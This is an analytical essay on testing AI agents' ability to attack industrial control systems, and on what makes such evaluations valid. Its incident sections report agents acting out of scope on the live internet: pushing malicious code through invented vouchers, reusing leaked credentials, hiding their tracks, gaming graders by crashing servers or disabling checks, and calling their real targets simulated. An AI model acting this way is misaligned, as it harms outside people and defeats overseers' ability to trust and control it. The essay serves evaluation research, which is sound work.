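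All five models are now some way behind the best available, such as the two that beat Zero Energy. GPT-5.5 had already turned 38 of its 40 process-relevant writes into sustained effects, so newer models have almost no room to improve on that part of the test. They could still do better at reaching the two harder PLCs. Measuring progress beyond that would require more difficult processes or operators who respond.

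### Reconstructing an attack on a water plant

According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tried to speed up adversary emulation with an AI agent. In adversary emulation, defenders reproduce a particular attacker's methods, improve their defences and then rerun the attack to see whether the changes worked. In summer 2025, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 attack a model of a water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for the US government.

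The laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Saving that much time would let defenders test many more changes to a system. But the figure of several weeks is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the agent, not the result of a matched trial. The researchers had also built tools that let the model take common actions on the network without working out each one. If a team ran only one attack, the time needed to build those tools could use up much of the saving.

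In one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and the model switched to another known technique that worked. This shows some ability to adapt, which many of the agents in the Canadian study lacked, but it is a single episode and Anthropic gives no success rate. Experts who knew which attack they wanted directed the agent, so the study is evidence of how much an agent can speed up expert work. PLCBench is better evidence of what an agent can do without an expert's help.

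Anthropic calls the plant model "high-fidelity" but does not say in which respects. The accuracy of the water chemistry would hardly matter for testing whether defenders can detect an intruder on the plant's computers.

### Moving real equipment

The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated laboratory where they could move physical equipment, whereas neither PLCBench nor the water-plant study involved a working plant. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when blocked.

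Unlike in PLCBench, the agents here started from a compromised machine at the edge of the network and had to find a way to the industrial part, and their commands moved real machinery. A motor that turns at the agent's command shows that the agent controls it, which is roughly equivalent to a process-relevant write in PLCBench. Whether the agent could then damage a plant depends on what the motor drives and how the control system responds.

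Accounts of the test differ on how much of the attack the reported time covers. Townsend says the attack took just over 16 minutes to get from the compromised edge of the network to the industrial control network. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies the same figure to both breaching the network and manipulating the equipment. The difference matters to defenders because, in Townsend's version, they still have some time to stop the attack before it manipulates the equipment.

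Success in all eight scenarios also leaves the agents' success rate uncertain. If they had one attempt at each scenario, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate would run from 68% to 100%. If they had several attempts, their success rate per attempt could be much lower. For example, an agent that fails half the time would have a 78% chance of completing all eight scenarios with up to five attempts at each.

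Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* describes the company's industrial laboratories as replicating real equipment and software. Such laboratories are good for testing whether an attack is possible. Estimating how often it would succeed in real plants would also require scenarios that resemble those plants, including their mistakes and defences.

### A plan is not an attack

The security company Frenos tested only whether models could plan attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach particular objectives. The company ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan.

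Three of the models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The strongest foreign open-weight model reached 36%, and the strongest American open-weight model reached 5%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so other researchers cannot check the scores against their own, and plant operators cannot tell whether anyone can use the models that scored about 90%.

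Planning tests are cheap and safe enough to repeat thousands of times, but they can't show whether a plan would work. In PLCBench, 98 of the 240 runs ended before the agent had obtained valid data from the PLC. A written plan could have covered that step in one line, and a grader might have marked it correct. Later failures would be even harder to spot in a written plan, because the agent learns how a process responds only by changing something and observing the result.

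A low planning score could also underestimate an agent. An agent that can act gets error messages and readings that may help it correct a bad plan, and extra process information helped agents a great deal in PLCBench. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told reporters that the company had used a relatively simple set-up, and that more context and feedback could have improved the models' performance. So the 90% planning result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often these models would succeed in a real attack.

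A model's plans matter if a skilled person will carry them out. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use. To measure the danger of such help, evaluators would need to compare people who have the model with similar people who do not. Planning scores and autonomous agents' success rates cannot replace that comparison.

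### Why these rates do not apply to cars

PLCBench, the water-plant study, and the Booz Allen and Frenos tests all dealt with industrial systems, and none had an agent attack a vehicle network. An agent might do better or worse against a car, for several reasons.

The first obstacle in PLCBench was learning to communicate with an unfamiliar PLC. An agent already connected to a car's internal network could read all the traffic immediately, but it would still have to work out what the messages meant and which ones the controllers would accept. A controller may also reject a command once the car is moving, as in Koscher and colleagues' runway tests. A stationary PLC has no obvious equivalent of this restriction.

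Time is another difference. The PLCBench runs lasted 118 hours in total and had at most 100 actions each, so the agents took at least 18 seconds per action on average, including time spent watching the process. A tank changes slowly enough for an agent to act, see the result and try again at this pace, but a car at 25 metres per second travels about 440 metres in the time one action takes. The agent could not correct an attack during a single braking manoeuvre, so its skill at adjusting a water level step by step may be of little use there.

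Harm would also need a different definition for a car. Holding a tank in a dangerous state for 30 seconds is a reasonable test of control over a slow process, but a car can crash after a fault that lasts less than a second, and many longer faults would only make the driver pull over.

The vehicle studies described earlier can help show what a successful attack might do, but not whether an agent could find and carry out such an attack. Testing that would require an agent, real vehicle controllers connected to a simulated car, and a score based on how the car moved.

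## Whether the fidelity checks hold when the attacker is an AI agent

An evaluator who wants to let an agent attack a simulated car can use engineers' existing methods for checking whether a testbed is good enough for a particular claim. PLCBench applied several of these checks to agents. But a testbed that passes them may still give less trustworthy results for an agent than for a scripted attack, in which the experimenters choose every action in advance.

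That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The testbed is faithful to the real target in the respects that matter.
2. Each run is independent of the others.
3. The attacker can solve the task in the way the designers intended.
4. The score reflects the achievement that the designers meant to measure.
5. The attacker stays inside the testbed and acts there as it would outside.

If all five premises hold, an agent's success rate is a fair estimate of how often it would succeed against the systems the testbed represents. With a scripted attack, engineers can check most of the premises, and they need not worry about how the attacker would act elsewhere, because a script does the same thing wherever it runs. An agent can undermine all five, and a single AISI evaluation in July 2026 had problems with every one.

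### The July 2026 incident

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models across the two, for 122 runs in total, and asked the agents to find a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 runs and took 19 actions on the live internet, some of them against real people.

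| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour.

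The other five models had no out-of-scope runs, but this is limited evidence of good behaviour. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly among them, each model had about nine. A model that went out of scope in 10% of runs would still have about a 39% chance of staying in scope for all nine.

Other evaluations failed in similar ways that year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems, and OpenAI also disclosed incidents.

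### An agent chooses its own route

The team at RWTH Aachen followed a script when it attacked its model power grid, so it knew beforehand which equipment the attack would affect and therefore which of the model's flaws mattered.

An AI agent chooses its attack route during the run, so the route may depend on a detail the testbed's builders got wrong or never considered, such as the configuration mistake on Zero Energy.

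An agent's persistence makes this problem worse. The search program that Borg and colleagues used found many failures that occurred in only one of their two driving simulators. An agent that tries one route after another is also searching. If a route through a range works only because of a builder's mistake, a persistent agent is more likely to find it than a script written to follow other routes. Testbed errors may therefore account for a disproportionate share of agents' successes.

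Attackers that learn by trial and error inside a simulator are probably the most exposed to this. Training on a simulated network is quick, so researchers can train an attacking program there and then try it on an emulated network that runs real software. Suppose the simulator always reports immediately whether an attempt worked, while a real machine often returns nothing or something misleading. A program that learned to rely on those reports would look skilled in the simulator but might fail on the emulated network. Testing it there is a good way to find out, but the test can't reveal flaws that both networks share, such as having no users who might notice something odd.

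A language model learns most of its skills before it encounters a particular range, so it is less likely to depend on one simulator's quirks. It can still do better on a simplified target, as agents did on PLCBench's software controller.

In the July incident, the unexpected route was the internet. AISI had provided access so that agents could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to act against real people. This part of the environment was fully realistic because it was real, but AISI had not thought of it as part of the target. If the supply-chain attack had worked and somehow led an agent to the protected data, the run would have provided no evidence about whether the agent could get through the range's own defences.

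Evaluators can examine the routes that agents took, though they cannot validate every route an agent might take. After a successful run, they can list the testbed features that the attack depended on and compare each one with real systems. This is more work than validating one script, and they would have to repeat it for each new model. It also helps only with successful runs, because when an agent fails, a real network might have offered a way in that the builders left out, and the record of the run would not show it.

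### What one run leaves for the next

AISI could rebuild its virtual machines between runs, but it could not undo what agents had done on the internet. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used this material.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused account credentials that an agent running a different model had left behind. Sol went out of scope in only one of its 35 runs, and because it used the leftover credentials in that run, the run is poor evidence of what Sol would have done in a clean environment.

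Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of 11% to 35%, but it assumes the runs were independent. If six of the nine agents went out of scope only because they found messages left by an earlier agent, and would otherwise have behaved like the rest, the rate in a clean environment would be nearer 3 in 37, or 8%, which is below the interval. More runs would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error, because the new agents could have found the same messages.

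Leftovers can distort a measure of skill too. An agent that picks up another's work gets credit for steps it did not carry out.

AISI's 122 runs were supposed to be separate attempts, but contamination turned some of them into joint ones. A real attacker might run many agents at once and let them share what they find, in which case the contaminated runs would be the realistic ones. However, a claim about what a team of agents can do requires testing several teams that each start clean.

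Verified resets work as well against agents as against scripts if evaluators control everything an agent can change. PLCBench could restore and check a controller's stored values, but nobody can do that for a public website.

### A solvable task that looks impossible

In some of the July runs, AISI misconfigured the prompt, the written instructions the agent receives at the start. This led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge.

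A known-solution check might not have caught this. The reference solution can work perfectly on the range's machines even if the prompt is wrong or incomplete, because the person who wrote the solution already knows what the prompt should have included. An agent has only the prompt to go on, so the check has to cover the instructions as well as the machines, perhaps by giving the exact prompt to someone who has not seen the solution. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

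With a scripted attack, this kind of mistake wastes time or, at worst, makes the defences look more effective than they are. But an agent that cannot find the intended solution keeps looking for another until its budget runs out. A fault in the task can therefore change what the agent does as well as whether it succeeds.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July, describes a similar, earlier incident in which a model was given a cyber task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed because AISI had built those systems securely. The first out-of-scope action in the new incident took place four days after AISI published this account.

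Faulty prompts don't fully explain why agents went out of scope. AISI says that in some runs, agents did so even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Rerunning the evaluation in a closed copy of the environment, with and without the faulty prompt, would show how much of the behaviour came from the mistake.

### Points for the wrong achievement

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is supposed to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched the records of its past evaluations for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) reports the results and divides the cases into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information that gives away the answer. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

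| Benchmark | What some agents did | Runs that passed by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Disabled checks in the software | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

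Most of these figures are small, but 4.8% could matter a lot. If a model appeared to pass 20% of its attempts on a benchmark, and 4.8 percentage points of that came from crashing servers, nearly a quarter of its successes would not be the kind the benchmark was meant to count.

CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and recommends AI tools that can search all the records. If 0.3% of the records contained cheating, a reviewer who read 100 chosen at random would have only a 26% chance of seeing any.

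AISI's July study counted attempts to cheat instead of successes. It used a language model to search cyber evaluation records for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. All five models tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are much higher than CAISI's, but that does not mean the models AISI tested were less honest, because many attempts fail and the two organisations used different models and tasks. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. It suspects that how developers train a model matters more.

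An independent record is essential here, but it does not settle what should count as success. Network logs kept out of the agent's reach would have correctly shown that CAISI's server had stopped responding. The error was in the scoring rule, under which a crashed server counted as proof that the agent had exploited a particular flaw. PLCBench's rules were harder to satisfy by accident or trickery because they required the simulated process itself to stay in the harmful state.

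Asking an agent whether it cheated is much less reliable than checking a record of what it did. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Models often cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore has people review the records behind its published results, and says that to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

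Real attackers don't follow rules either, so whether an evaluation should reward cheating as resourcefulness depends on what would carry over to a real target. An agent that looks up the walkthrough for a public puzzle has demonstrated almost nothing about its danger to a particular company, because no walkthrough exists for that company's network. Crashing a server would carry over, since a company might lose a day's business. Evaluators should record a crash as evidence that the agent can disrupt a service, separately from evidence that it can break in.

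### Staying inside the test

AISI insists that the July incident was not a sandbox escape. It had given the agents internet access on purpose, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. In a blog post the day after AISI's disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison called the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters, quoting AISI's technical report on both points (Willison, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought it obvious that AISI should not have allowed open access, and that others said an agent told to hack into something could be expected to do so.

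The critics have a point about the open access. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of such access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave as intended needed that instruction. But open access and a hacking task cannot fully explain what happened, since most runs had both and stayed within scope.

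The range's boundary was also less obvious than a test track's. OpenAI explains that AISI treated Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and because the task did not require them. That definition is sensible, but an agent with permission to use the internet has to work out the boundary for itself unless someone tells it where it is.

### What the agents took to be real

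An AI agent attacking a testbed may behave differently because of the test conditions, and anything it can read could prompt the change. Engineers have met a milder version of this problem in a target. The brake controller that Koscher and colleagues studied behaved differently on jack stands than on a runway.

Agents can learn a lot about where they are. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that in an April 2026 experiment, a sandboxed agent worked out AISI's name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

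The July evidence is mixed on what the agents took to be real. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the model's reasoning treated the outside website as real but the people on it as part of the test. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 and other models in it. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

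In the replications, the model correctly concluded that the people were simulated, but its reasoning was bad. In the original incident, the same kind of reasoning led it to target real people. The researchers are therefore right to object to the reasoning itself, because it would reach the same conclusion whether or not the people were real, and so offers no protection to anyone outside the test.

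The model's answers to direct questions also need caution. AISI's cheating study found that models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, and an answer to a question about harm may not reflect whatever influenced the attack. Still, the answers and the attack together are worrying under most interpretations. Either the answers were sincere and the model attacked people it took to be real, or they weren't, and asking a model about the scope of a test is a poor way to find out how it will act.

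The hardest problem for an evaluator is not knowing the direction of the error. An agent that suspects a test might behave better than usual because someone is watching, which would make it look safer than it is, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous. It might also hold back its skills. An evaluator therefore cannot simply add a safety margin.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. An improvement due to training should carry over to ordinary use, while one due to awareness might not. Not all newer models have behaved better, however. In September 2026, AISI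 reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

None of the six checks on an experiment was designed for this problem. The closest is the physical comparison, which here would mean letting the agent act against real people and seeing whether it behaves as it did in the simulation. AISI did that by accident, and nobody could justify doing it on purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues instead recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that everything is simulated. This cautious rule will sometimes count against a model that would have behaved well outside the simulation, but it stops evaluators from accepting an excuse that the July agents also used when acting against real targets.

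### A success is still a success

An agent's successes are still evidence of its capabilities even if all five premises are in doubt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (December 2024) argues that completing a task conclusively shows that a model has the capability, which sets a lower bound on what it can do. One of the paper's examples is finding a class of software vulnerability. Suspecting that it is in a test does not give an agent the skill to find a vulnerability.

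An agent's success is conclusive only if it is genuine. If the agent found the answer online, its success doesn't show that it could have worked out the attack itself. Evaluators also need to check who did the work, as the reused accounts show. Once they have ruled out these problems, one success is as good evidence of capability for an agent as it was for Miller and Valasek.

According to the paper, if a model solves 60% of a set of tasks, evaluators can predict statistically how it will do on other tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far the capability transfers to a different context. GPT-5.5's PLCBench results therefore show that it can push a simulated water tank out of its safe range through certain PLCs, but they do not establish a success rate against water plants.

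The July incident is good evidence of the same limited kind. One clean record of an agent deceiving a stranger without being told to is enough to show that this can happen, whatever was wrong with the prompts or the resets. AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and declines to estimate how likely it is elsewhere. That seems right, because the contamination between runs and the faulty prompts make 9 in 43 a poor estimate of the rate, even for the same models on the same range.

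The incident also supports the engineers' preference for records that the attacker cannot control. AISI learned of the actions from security monitoring outside the agents' reach. The agent behind the most serious attack had edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, so anyone relying on the public record might have missed the attack. But the monitoring was general-purpose and looked for unusual data transfers, not for agents exceeding their scope, which helps explain why detection took three days. Engineers can usually wait until a scripted run ends to read their records, but with an agent, a person or an automated system may have to read them during the run.

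### Realism against containment

AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers use it to find tools and information, and because AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do. Irregular, which builds cyber evaluations and had its own incidents to explain, also argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is at times critical, because without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity".

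After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that it could resume most testing after tightening control of internet access, adding monitoring during runs, and reassessing the design of its evaluations and their environments. Internet access is no longer open by default, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes, and evaluators now have to justify giving it to an agent.

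Closing the range off from the internet makes the test less realistic, but how much this matters depends on the claim. An agent that needs the internet only to download standard tools can use copies stored inside the range, and probably loses little. An agent that would look up unfamiliar software loses more, unless the evaluators also copy the documentation. If an agent's best plan is to deceive an outsider, it cannot do so in a closed range. Results from a closed range therefore support claims about attackers working without outside help, and may understate the abilities of an agent that is good at getting help.

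Closing the range to the internet also makes the results more accurate, a benefit that people who argue for realism tend to overlook. Agents cannot look up public solutions, leave messages for one another on public websites or mistake an unrelated project for part of the task, and evaluators can restore everything the agents have changed. In the July evaluation, open access made the environment more like a real attacker's but made the results harder to interpret.

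The hardest routes to contain are those that involve people. Evaluators could have language models play software maintainers in a closed range, but the success rate would then depend heavily on how gullible those models were. In July, a real maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it, while a simulated one might have accepted it every time or never. To make the simulated maintainers realistically suspicious, evaluators would need data on how real ones respond, which they could collect from consenting study participants. Participants who know about the study may be more alert than a maintainer clearing a backlog, so the data would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

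A closed range also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. If a model scores lower than its predecessor, that may be because the predecessor could use the internet. AISI can find out by rerunning some of the older models under the new restrictions, which would take some computing time.

A testbed has less room to compromise on the safety of people outside it. AISI (2026) wrote in its October follow-up that evaluation environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Critics of the Jeep demonstration made much the same demand in 2015 when they asked why Miller and Valasek had not used a test track. A track would have been less realistic without a truck approaching from behind, but the transmission would still have failed.
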